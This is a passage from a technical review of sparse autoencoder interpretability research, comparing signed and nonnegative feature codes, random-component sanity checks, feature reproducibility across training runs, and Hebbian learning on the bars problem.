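They trained TopK, AbsTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on two middle layers of each of four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Each SAE had 16 times as many features as the activations had dimensions. For TopK and AbsTopK, k was about a tenth of the number of dimensions, or 51 for the smallest model and 256 for the largest.

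At the same k, AbsTopK usually reconstructed the activations more accurately, and replacing the original activations with its reconstructions degraded the language model's predictions less. This doesn't show that concepts have two sides, because every nonnegative code with k active features is also a permitted signed code, so the best signed code can't be worse. A signed dictionary of m elements also offers 2m directions, since each element can be added or subtracted.

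Zhu and colleagues then ran six tests from SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE evaluations. The table gives averages over the eight combinations of model and layer for which they list scores. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Test | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Disable the classifier for one class without harming the others | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
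| Change one fact about an entity without changing others | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Detect a known concept from a few features | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Avoid feature absorption | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Remove hazardous biology knowledge but keep general knowledge | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

AbsTopK had the highest score in 40 of the 48 comparisons. Its lead is clearest in the first two tests, where the experimenter removes a selected set of features and checks what a classifier can still do. A signed feature may have an advantage here because, if it covers both male and female, removing it removes both, whereas a nonnegative SAE would need two removals. In the other four tests, the average differences are only 0.01 to 0.03.

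They also steered Qwen3 4B and Gemma 2 2B towards refusing harmful requests. At layer 18 of Qwen3, the safety score on the HarmBench benchmark rose from 17.0 without steering to 81.3 with AbsTopK, 78.2 with TopK and 79.1 with JumpReLU. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 77.3% to 75.9%, 75.2% and 75.0% respectively. AbsTopK beat the other two SAEs on both measures at all four layers tested. It came close to difference in means, a supervised method that takes the average activation on examples with a concept and subtracts the average on examples without it.

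None of these tests measures whether a person can name a feature. Zhu and colleagues left out automated interpretability scores because other researchers had questioned their reliability. Their direct evidence about meaning is a case study in which one feature had positive weights for "man" and negative weights for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. This shows that such features exist, but not how common they are.

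### Signed features at half the width

In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) gave the signed SAE half as many features to account for the doubled number of directions. They started from the Gated SAE, a nonnegative design that computes separately whether a feature fires and how strongly. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first computation, so it doesn't shrink the weights of active features. In the signed version, a feature has a positive weight when its input exceeds an upper threshold, a negative weight when its input falls below a lower one, and zero weight in between.

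On artificial data made from two-sided axes, the signed version worked as intended. It reached a reconstruction error of 0.009963 with 128 features, while the nonnegative version needed 256 features to reach 0.009956. So nonnegativity does split a two-sided axis into two features when the data contain one.

A harder artificial dataset had 16 such axes in a plane. When two or more axes were active at once, fewer than 5% of the axes had a single signed feature that matched both their direction and their sign. This is an extreme case of superposition, but the result shows that removing the constraint doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds two-sided axes.

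Wieciech and colleagues then trained SAEs halfway through Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, on the output of an MLP layer, the output of an attention layer (which moves information between tokens), and the residual stream. The signed SAEs had 16,384 features, and the nonnegative ones had 32,768. With about 64 features active per token, the share of variance explained differed by between −0.008 and +0.022, and the signed SAEs explained more at three of the six places. Cutting the nonnegative SAEs to 16,384 features barely changed these differences, so a shortage of features for the second side of each axis doesn't seem to have limited the nonnegative SAEs.

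The signed SAEs left far fewer features unused. On the MLP output of Pythia-1B, about 74% of the nonnegative features never fired, compared with about 0.2% of the signed ones. That left roughly 8,600 working nonnegative features and 16,350 working signed ones, so the two dictionaries differ in much more than sign. Wieciech and colleagues also trained the two versions differently. They tuned the signed version's starting thresholds separately for each place and held them fixed for the first 18% of training, while the nonnegative version had a much shorter warm-up.

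### Do the two sides of a feature belong together?

The most informative part of the paper for interpretability is a blinded audit. Wieciech and colleagues sampled 150 features that fired with both signs, 25 from each of the six places. For each sign, they collected the eight stretches of text where the feature fired most strongly and four chosen at random from the rest. They marked the token on which the feature fired but hid the strength and the sign.

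Two language models judged the items, each in its own random order. They first described each side, then classified the two sides as opposites, related but not opposite, unrelated, or impossible to decide.

The judges agreed that the two sides were opposites for only 2 of the 135 signed features on which they reached a consensus, or 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 4.7%. One of the rare exceptions contrasted concrete, countable nouns with abstract plurals. Most features looked like the controls, as the share of pairs judged unrelated shows:

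| What the judges compared | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Two sides of a signed gated feature | 64% |
| Two sides of an AbsTopK feature | 59% |
| Two nonnegative gated features with nearly opposite directions | 63% |
| Sides taken at random from different features | 65% |

The two sides of a signed feature were thus about as unrelated as two sides picked at random. Wieciech and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that signed features would do better than random pairs, but the audit didn't support it.

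The judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). When both sets of text came from the same side of the same feature, they recognized a relation in only 75% of cases. They did recognize obvious oppositions, correctly labeling all four test items with clear opposites. A bigger limitation is that both judges found both sides at least partly interpretable for only 36% of the signed features, and judges can't identify an opposition between sides that make no sense individually. But two opposites are very few even among those 36%, which is about 54 features.

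The training objective explains this result. Suppose two features are equally common, never occur together, and have directions with cosine c, where c is zero or negative. If they have to share one signed element, the best choice of direction loses a fraction

(1 + c) / 2

of their energy. The loss is half if the directions are perpendicular, a quarter if c is −0.5, and zero if they are exact opposites. Nothing in this formula refers to meaning. Two unrelated concepts that happen to point in opposite directions share an element for free, while "hot" and "cold" would share one at a considerable cost if a model represented them with perpendicular directions.

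The design of the SAE also affects how many features appear to have two sides. In the half-width SAEs that Wieciech and colleagues trained, 4% to 28% of working signed gated features were roughly balanced between positive and negative weights, depending on the place in the model, compared with 71% to 96% for AbsTopK. Both methods used the same activations, so these percentages should have been closer if balanced features mostly reflected two-sided concepts in the language model.

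Nonnegativity could split real axes, which is Zhu and colleagues' reading, or it could keep apart unrelated meanings that a signed feature would combine under one number. The man/woman feature supports the first reading, but the audit supports the second for most features. If nonnegativity often split real axes, nonnegative features with nearly opposite directions should often have opposite meanings, but the judges considered 63% of such pairs in the audit unrelated. The audit included only 30 of these pairs, however, and the models were small by current standards, so larger models could still have more nameable axes.

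Quantities that are active on most tokens may be an exception. Xiaoqing Sun, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) that features which fire very often tend to form opposite pairs, and that each pair reconstructs one particular direction in the residual stream. This fits Dorrell's explanation of opposite pairs. But such features are a minority, and two features that point in opposite directions don't necessarily have labels with opposite meanings.

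Wieciech and colleagues also tested what signed features do inside the language model. They set a feature to a strongly positive value and then a strongly negative one, and compared how the two changes affected the probability of every next token. A score of 1 means the effects were exact opposites, and −1 means they were the same. Signed features scored 0.83 on average. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because pushing either way disrupted the model in similar ways. Pairs of nearly opposite nonnegative features also scored below zero.

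Signed features therefore gave two-way control over the output, even though their two sides rarely had opposite meanings to a reader. Since a feature can be useful for controlling a network without being easy to name, the steering results for AbsTopK are also limited evidence about interpretability.

One could also describe the positive and negative sides of each signed feature separately, as researchers sometimes do with neurons. The two sides could then be unrelated without being harder to name. If each side were as easy to name as a nonnegative feature, nonnegativity would affect only how meanings are grouped into units, not whether they are clear. The audit covered the relation between sides but not this comparison.

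### A nonnegative code without an SAE

Semi-NMF keeps the nonnegative code but has no encoder and no sparsity penalty on the code. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* applies it to the activations of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small. The dictionaries have 100 to 400 elements, far fewer than those of most SAEs. The data are only 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts.

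The method imposes sparsity only on the dictionary. After each update, it keeps the largest entries of each dictionary element by magnitude and sets the rest to zero. Each element keeps 1% of the neurons in the two larger models and 5% in GPT-2 small. A feature is therefore a small group of neurons that tend to be active together. This is closer to Hoyer's experiments with sparse dictionary elements than to an SAE.

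The learned features include the word "resonate", the act of establishing or implementing something, and historical documentation. To test the features systematically, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe each one from the texts with the largest weights, then write five sentences that fit the description and five neutral sentences. For each sentence, they took the highest cosine similarity between the feature and the activations on any token. The detection score is the logarithm of the ratio of the average similarity on fitting sentences to the average on neutral ones, so a score of zero means the description doesn't help predict where the feature appears.

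In the 100-element dictionaries, more than 75% of features scored above zero across the layers tested. The average score varied a lot with depth. In Llama it fell from 2.99 in the first layer to 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last. Semi-NMF did about as well as large public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and better than SAEs with 100 features trained on the same small dataset.

The comparison with the small SAEs is fairer in size and data, but the conditions suited semi-NMF. SAEs with so few features and so little data were hard to train. With weak sparsity pressure, their features fired too often, and with strong pressure, many never fired. The researchers worked hard on this baseline, training 252 SAEs and checking 2,520 saved versions to find usable ones. Still, the small SAEs may have done poorly mainly because they were trained on only 200 sentences, so the result may not apply to SAEs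 trained under normal conditions. The large public SAEs had far more data and features, although the researchers tested only 100 randomly chosen features per layer.

Sparsity in the dictionary did not matter much for detection. When each element kept 10% of the neurons instead of 1%, the average score in Llama fell from 2.99 to 2.51 in the first layer but rose from 0.81 to 1.03 in layer 12. Steering got worse at most layers. This suggests that the descriptions don't need very sparse elements to work, though an element with 10% of the neurons is still fairly sparse.

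For the steering test, the researchers gave the model the opening words "I think that" and amplified one feature while the model continued the sentence. They sampled eight continuations at each of seven strengths in both directions, for a total of 112 per feature. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 on fluency, and the researchers counted only the best combination of strength and direction. Semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE at every layer tested in Llama and Gemma, and often matched or beat difference in means.

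These scores were higher than the alternatives' but low in absolute terms. In Llama, the combined score for concept and fluency ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23. A feature could also score in this test by being subtracted, but a nonnegative code never subtracts features. The test therefore measures the quality of the directions more than any benefit of adding them.

In a further experiment on the days of the week in GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days shared a core group of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the model's scores for all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying Thursday's own neurons raised the score for "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered the scores for most of the other days. Although the code adds features together, adding a feature can still suppress an output. The term "parts-based" therefore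 needs some care here, because in Lee and Seung's faces an added nose could never darken an eye.

The researchers relate the shared neurons to feature splitting. When they applied semi-NMF with progressively fewer elements, features for single days merged into broader ones such as "weekend" and "day of the week". To check whether such hierarchies affect the model's output, they compared the tokens that broad and narrow features promoted. In Llama, a broad feature's most promoted tokens included 46% of those promoted by its narrower features, compared with 5% for randomly chosen features. They conclude that splitting may reflect how the language model builds specific concepts from shared neurons and need not be a side effect of SAE training. Splitting could have both causes, since Dorrell's argument shows only that the SAE objective would favour splitting a general concept however the model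 builds it.

Semi-NMF produces nameable features without an SAE's encoder or a sparsity penalty on the code. Barez and colleagues consider its features competitive with those of SAEs in small evaluations, but note that systematic comparisons at large scale remain limited. The more important gap for the question about nonnegativity is that the experiments did not include a signed version of semi-NMF with the same sparse dictionary elements.

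None of these three studies changed the sign constraint alone, at equal sparsity, and then scored how interpretable the features were. Zhu and colleagues came closest to changing only the constraint, since TopK and AbsTopK used the same k, but they didn't score interpretability. Wieciech and colleagues had judges read the features, but asked them about opposition rather than interpretability. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* scores descriptions but keeps the code nonnegative throughout. A more direct test would compare an AbsTopK SAE with a TopK SAE that has twice as many features and the same k, then score descriptions of each signed side separately.

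### Making the dictionary nonnegative as well

Researchers tightened the nonnegativity constraint in autoencoders by restricting negative weights, years before anyone trained SAEs on language models. In 2012, Lemme, Reinhart and Steil trained sparse autoencoders on handwritten digits and faces with a rule that kept the weights nonnegative. The features were parts-based, and the codes were very similar across different starting values and network sizes. In 2016, Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui penalized negative weights in a sparse autoencoder and reported that this made its features more parts-based than an ordinary sparse autoencoder's.

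The second comparison is useful because hidden units in sparse autoencoders of that period typically had outputs between 0 and 1, so their codes were already nonnegative. The change towards parts therefore came from the sign of the connection weights. This agrees with the theory of NMF, but it makes these results a poor guide to current SAEs, whose dictionaries have mixed signs. Barez and colleagues also warn that removing negative values from language model activations, which ordinary NMF requires, may distort the structure of the activations.

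The problem doesn't arise in many image-recognition networks, because a ReLU has already made the activations nonnegative. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2021) extracted concepts from such networks with NMF, clustering and PCA, and tested the results both on people and with computed measures. NMF gave the best combination of interpretability and faithfulness to the network.

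This is some of the most direct evidence that people find NMF's components easier to understand, but the three methods differ in several ways at once. PCA allows negative weights, but it also requires perpendicular directions and doesn't favour sparse codes. Clustering already has a nonnegative code that is as sparse as possible, so NMF's advantage over it must come from something else, such as its ability to combine several components in one image.

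## Experiments: testing interpretable features against random and known ones

To test whether nameable features are also the true components of the data, some researchers train SAEs on artificial data whose components they know. Others replace part of the SAE, or the whole language model, with random numbers and check whether the features look any worse.

### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them with positive weights. They trained TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on this data, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, so the SAEs' size and sparsity matched the data. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of data points, so a single point can have more or fewer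 than k active features. Matryoshka SAEs arrange their features in nested groups, each of which is trained to reconstruct the data by itself.

When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although their reconstructions captured 67% to 73% of the variance. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features, with a match defined as a cosine similarity above 0.8.

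In a more realistic version, the rarest features occurred in about one data point in 300,000 and the most common in one in 16. All four types now captured about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. A reconstruction can be decent with so few correct features because the rare ones account for little of the activity. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of it, and the most common 43% for almost 99%.

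TopK and BatchTopK both produce sparse, nonnegative codes and differ only in whether they pick the largest values for each data point or for each batch. Yet in the simpler test TopK recovered nearly all the true features, while BatchTopK recovered almost none. Nonnegativity and sparsity therefore can't determine whether an SAE finds the true features. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's stricter rule allows fewer alternative solutions. TopK also did best on a benchmark with correlated features, where its average best match with the true features was 0.64, against 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

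Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, attribute much of the problem to the encoder. Their method, ConSDL, replaces the trained encoder with a search for the best nonnegative code for each data point, as in classical sparse coding. It then re-estimates the active weights without the sparsity penalty, because the penalty makes them too small. It also discourages features that are active together from having similar directions.

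They tested it on 16 artificial datasets with 3,072 to 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, about 60 of them active at a time. ConSDL recovered the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in every case. The SAEs did worse as the number of features grew and their frequencies became more uneven. With equal frequencies, the average similarity between TopK's dictionary elements and the true ones fell from 0.98 at 3,072 features to 0.23 at 9,216. TopK reached 99.9% in the other study even though that study packed its features more densely, so training details probably matter too.

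ConSDL's success supports nonnegative sparse coding, since it shows that the constraints can be enough to recover the features if the search is thorough. But the artificial features occurred independently and pointed in random directions, so the data contained no pairs of related features like "dog" and "labrador". The results don't show what happens when the objective itself favours the wrong features.

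### Strokes and whole digits

The true components of handwritten digits are also unknown, but people can see whether a dictionary element is a pen stroke or a whole digit. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared several SAEs on MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, using dictionaries of 1,000 elements. The ReLU SAE learned elements that look like whole digits, while JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK learned pen strokes. All of them had sparse, nonnegative codes, so these constraints can produce either parts or wholes, as in Hoyer's experiments.

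All four SAEs also learned an element that closely resembles the negative of the offset, the fixed image from which every reconstruction starts. When this element is active, it subtracts some of that image. It was the most frequently active element in the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. So even on simple images, the SAEs relied on the kind of cancellation that NMF rules out.

These four encoders choose all active features in one pass. Costa and colleagues also built an SAE based on matching pursuit, an older sparse coding algorithm that chooses them one at a time. It picks the element that best matches the image, subtracts that element's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. An element that merely overlaps with one already chosen then matches little of what remains. With the elements (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and the data point (1, 0), matching pursuit picks the first element and nothing remains,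 whereas a single pass activated both.

The matching-pursuit SAE first chose elements that look like clean, typical digits and gave them large weights. Later steps added pen strokes as corrections. Its dictionary contained more overlapping elements than the other SAEs' dictionaries, but the elements it chose for any single image overlapped less.

So one method describes a 7 as several strokes, and another describes it as a typical 7 with adjustments. Both descriptions are easy to read. Matching pursuit rebuilt the images more accurately, but how the elements look is no reason to call either set the true one.

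### SAEs with random parts

Since language models come with no list of true features, Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs that were largely unable to learn them. They used the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with 32 features per dimension, and compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted ones:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary elements keep their random starting directions. The encoder still learns when each feature fires and how strongly.
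- Soft-frozen decoder: the encoder learns freely, and each dictionary element can move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
- Frozen encoder: the input weights stay random, so each feature responds to a random direction. The SAE learns only the thresholds for firing and the dictionary.

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most dictionary elements had hardly moved.

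The table gives the scores of BatchTopK SAEs at a layer halfway through Gemma, with 160 features active on average. Probing uses only the best feature for each concept, such as a language or a profession. Causal editing tests whether swapping feature values can change one fact (the country Paris is in) without changing others (the language people speak there).

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
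|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The automated interpretability scores cover 200 features per SAE. A feature's score is the share of texts for which its description correctly predicted whether it fires, so guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.87 (0.88 in the paper's detailed results). With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

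Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline did so on every measure. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure: the soft-frozen decoder for interpretability (0.87) and editing (0.73), and the frozen decoder for probing (0.69). In their own tests, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per setting, the remaining comparisons don't establish that the methods are equally good.

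The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its elements can still learn quite a lot about true features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given true feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But an element that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach about 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

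Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity to about 0.31, only reduced the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. So these scores aren't very sensitive to whether the dictionary elements are correct. Both tests also make it much easier for random directions to score well, because probing picks the best of 73,728 features and editing trains a selection of features for the task.

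Another problem with the editing scores is that an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, because each score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how well the other facts are preserved. At a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. These scores may be so close only because no method could edit much there.

Defenders of SAEs could argue that meaning lies in groups of features rather than single ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by probing with the best five features. The trained SAEs beat the best baseline by 3% to 8%, which the researchers consider marginal. But in five of the six settings, the lead was larger with five features than with one, which gives the argument some support. If meaning does lie in groups, that would still be a problem for researchers who label and steer individual features. Korznikov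 and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a verdict against SAEs, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. In many settings, the two sets of SAEs had similar automated interpretability scores.

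As a control, they ran the trained models but replaced every token's input vector with fresh random noise, so that the same word had a different vector each time. The scores dropped close to chance. The SAEs in this control had the same sparse, nonnegative codes as the others, so sparsity and nonnegativity are not enough to make features look interpretable on arbitrary data.

The control lacked a stable connection between text and activations. In a random network, by contrast, a word usually starts from the same vector each time it occurs, so similar inputs still produce similar activations. A feature that fires only when the activation points far enough in one direction will pick out similar inputs, and a reader can name what they have in common. Sparsity keeps the selection narrow, and nonnegativity prevents the feature from also firing in the opposite direction. This may be enough to make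 a feature look interpretable, whether or not it corresponds to anything the network has learned.

An interpretability score depends on when a feature fires, which helps explain the frozen-decoder results. The encoder determines when a feature fires, and it can still learn when the decoder is frozen. Freezing the encoder did far more damage. The similar inputs that a random encoder selects are sometimes easy to describe, but those that a learned encoder selects are easy to describe much more often.

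Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained from random models, the entropy of the tokens on which each feature fires. This entropy is zero if a feature fires on a single token and high if its firing is spread over many different ones. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random models because most features responded to one or a few tokens.

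A feature is a better candidate for an abstract concept if it covers many different tokens and still has an accurate description. High entropy alone isn't enough, because the noise control's features also had high entropy, since they fired on unrelated tokens.

SAEs may also be describing random networks correctly. A random network does little more than pass on which word it received, so features for single words are a fair account of what it does. Heap and colleagues accept this as a possible reading, but they also cite evidence that trained models do better. Bricken and colleagues found that trained one-layer transformers had clearly higher interpretability scores than random ones, and other researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. But in Heap and colleagues' own tests, the gap was smaller for larger models,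 which are the ones people most want to understand.

### Do the same features appear again?

If an SAE finds the true features, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find them too. But two SAEs could also agree on features that aren't the true ones. If Dorrell is right that the objective favours absorption, every run might learn the same "dog" feature that doesn't activate on labradors.

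Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They paired up the features of the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if its two encoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7 and its two dictionary elements did too. The SAEs shared 42% of their features on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, where each had 32,768 features, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where each had 131,072. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

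Shared features had better interpretability scores on average, but many unshared ones were also easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, while its closest counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Such a feature can be useful even if another SAE doesn't learn it, but a clear description isn't enough to treat it as a discovery about the model.

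More training data makes features more repeatable without making them look better. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's criterion rose steeply:

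| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction and probing were close to the reference much earlier, and interpretability scores didn't improve consistently with more data. Training on unusually diverse activations raised interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but worsened reconstruction.

The overlap percentages may be too high. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe occupy the same position in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless the SAEs began from the same random values. Some features could then match because they started out alike. Their theorem also shows that more data leads to the same features only if all the best solutions share them, and it is unclear whether they do.

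In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) want SAEs to agree on which features describe each point, as well as on the dictionary. Suppose two SAEs both have the elements (1, 0), (0, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 3), and each may use two at a time. Either SAE can produce the point (2, 2) by adding the first two elements with weights of 2 or the last two with weights of 0.5. The SAEs could therefore describe the same point with different features even though their dictionaries are identical.

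Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs learn nearly the same dictionary and codes if their reconstruction errors are small, the dictionary elements that data points use are close to perpendicular, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. The last condition requires that, for any two features, one data point has the first, another has the second, and the two data points share no active features. This excludes nested concepts such as "labrador" and "dog", because every "labrador" token also has the "dog" feature and so shares it with every "dog" token.

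The identifiable SAE changes TopK in three ways: it allows negative weights, as AbsTopK does; it penalizes overlap between dictionary elements that are likely to be active together; and, in one version, it uses a five-step encoder. The table shows how similar the dictionaries were across runs and what share of active features the runs had in common.

| SAE | Dictionary, artificial data | Dictionary, Pythia-160M | Active features, Pythia-160M |
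|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| with overlap penalty | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| with penalty and five-step encoder | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The artificial data had positive and negative weights, so TopK was certain to do poorly on it. Signed codes had no guaranteed advantage on Pythia, but they made both the dictionary and the choice of active features more repeatable. The improvement was small on DINOv2, a vision model. At least in these tests, nonnegativity did not make features more reliable and may have made them less so.

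The five-step encoder was nearly perfect on artificial data. On Pythia it had the lowest reconstruction error but the least repeatable features, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training it. Choi and colleagues had more success searching for the best code, but their method needed re-estimated weights and an overlap penalty. Without these, almost 9,800 of 12,288 features never fired on Pythia-160M, and the similarity between runs was 0.29. The full method reached 0.81 on that model and averaged 0.84 across two language and two vision models. That average is only 1.9% above the best SAE, although the codes were 13.3% more consistent. Its features did about as well as ordinary SAE features at probing, so probing scores again did not reflect the difference.

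In Choi and colleagues' artificial datasets, methods whose features repeated well also recovered the true features well, with a correlation of 0.90 for dictionaries. Repetition is therefore a useful sign when the true features are unknown, but it is fallible, because different tests rank the methods differently. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more repeatable than TopK SAEs on real activations, whereas in Tang and colleagues' benchmark TopK recovered most of the true features and ReLU recovered none.

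Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best defence of SAEs against the seed results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature had, on average, a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. They used a looser criterion than Paulo and Belrose, comparing only dictionary elements.

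Removing stable features harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for how rarely those fire. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4% and 32%, respectively. Stable features were also 4.5 times as likely to have a perfect interpretability score, so if a feature looks interpretable, that is some evidence that it will reappear, though weak evidence in any single case.

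The unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space, so they weren't just noise. This suggests that SAEs find much the same region but divide it up differently, just as a network can tile a circle with units in many equally good ways. Such a region may have no single set of true features to recover.

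## Experiments: what features Hebbian networks learn

Researchers have tested Hebbian networks on images of lines since 1990, when Peter Földiák published a small network that learned to detect them. His test, now called the bars problem, uses images of 8 × 8 pixels. Each of the 16 possible horizontal and vertical lines appears with probability 1/8, independently of the others, so an image contains two lines on average. As in Hoyer's test, the true parts are known, but the images are not exact sums of them, because a pixel where two lines cross is no brighter than any other lit pixel.

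### Lines and bars

Földiák's network has 64 inputs and 16 output units, and every input and output is either 0 or 1. Akira Date's Japanese lecture notes, 伊達 (2005), *自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)*, describe its three learning rules. For input i and units k and j, they amount to

- input connections: Δqₖᵢ = β · yₖ · (xᵢ − qₖᵢ)
- inhibition between units: Δwₖⱼ = α · (yₖ · yⱼ − p²)
- thresholds: Δtₖ = γ · (yₖ − p)

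where p is a target for how often each unit should fire, and α, β and γ are learning rates. The first rule is Hebbian and moves each weight towards the average brightness of pixel i in the images on which unit k fires. The second is anti-Hebbian and strengthens the inhibition between two units that fire together more often than independent units would. The third makes a unit harder to activate if it fires too often and easier if it fires too rarely.

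After training, the units responded to single lines. This solution is stable if p is 1/8. Units that each detect one line fire on 1/8 of the images, and any two of them fire together on 1/64, which is p², so the thresholds and inhibition stay the same on average. The input weights settle at 1 for pixels on the unit's own line. Any other pixel is lit whenever its row or column is present, which happens in 15/64 of the images, so its weight settles at about 0.23.

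The same input rule produces prototypes in a winner-take-all network. Here it produces parts because several units can fire on one image. A unit still learns the average of the images on which it fires, but the other lines vary so much between these images that they leave only a faint, even background.

All units have the same target p, which is a weakness when some parts of the data are more common than others. If one line appeared in only 1/32 of the images, its detector would fire less often than p, and its threshold would drop until the detector also responded to other things. Features in language differ far more in frequency than that, so a single target would probably distort the rare ones.

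In *Learning Image Components for Object Recognition*, Spratling (2006) compared a competitive network with eight variants of NMF on several versions of the bars problem. An active unit in this network blocks its preferred pixels from exciting other units, rather than inhibiting those units directly. The remaining pixels can still excite them, so after one unit has responded to a row, the rest of the image can activate a unit for a column. Matching pursuit works in a similar way, by subtracting what it has already explained.

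Each algorithm ran 25 times, with new images each time. In the first test, with 32 units and 100 images, the network found an average of 15.9 of the 16 lines. A version whose input weights could not be negative found 14.6. Most NMF variants did poorly, but NMF with a sparseness constraint on the dictionary found 15.7, and NMF with constraints on both the dictionary and the code found all 16. The table shows the results for 400 images and 32 units or elements.

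| Version of the test | Plain NMF | Nonnegative sparse coding | NMF with a sparse dictionary | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard lines | misses many | all lines in every attempt | all lines in every attempt | all lines in every attempt |
| Crossings add up | mostly succeeds | nearly all lines | good results | reliable |
| Bars two pixels wide, with neighbours overlapping | very poor | good results | good results | all bars in most attempts |
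| Bars of unequal width and frequency | fails | all bars in 1 of 25 attempts | never finds all bars | all bars in 18 of 25 attempts |

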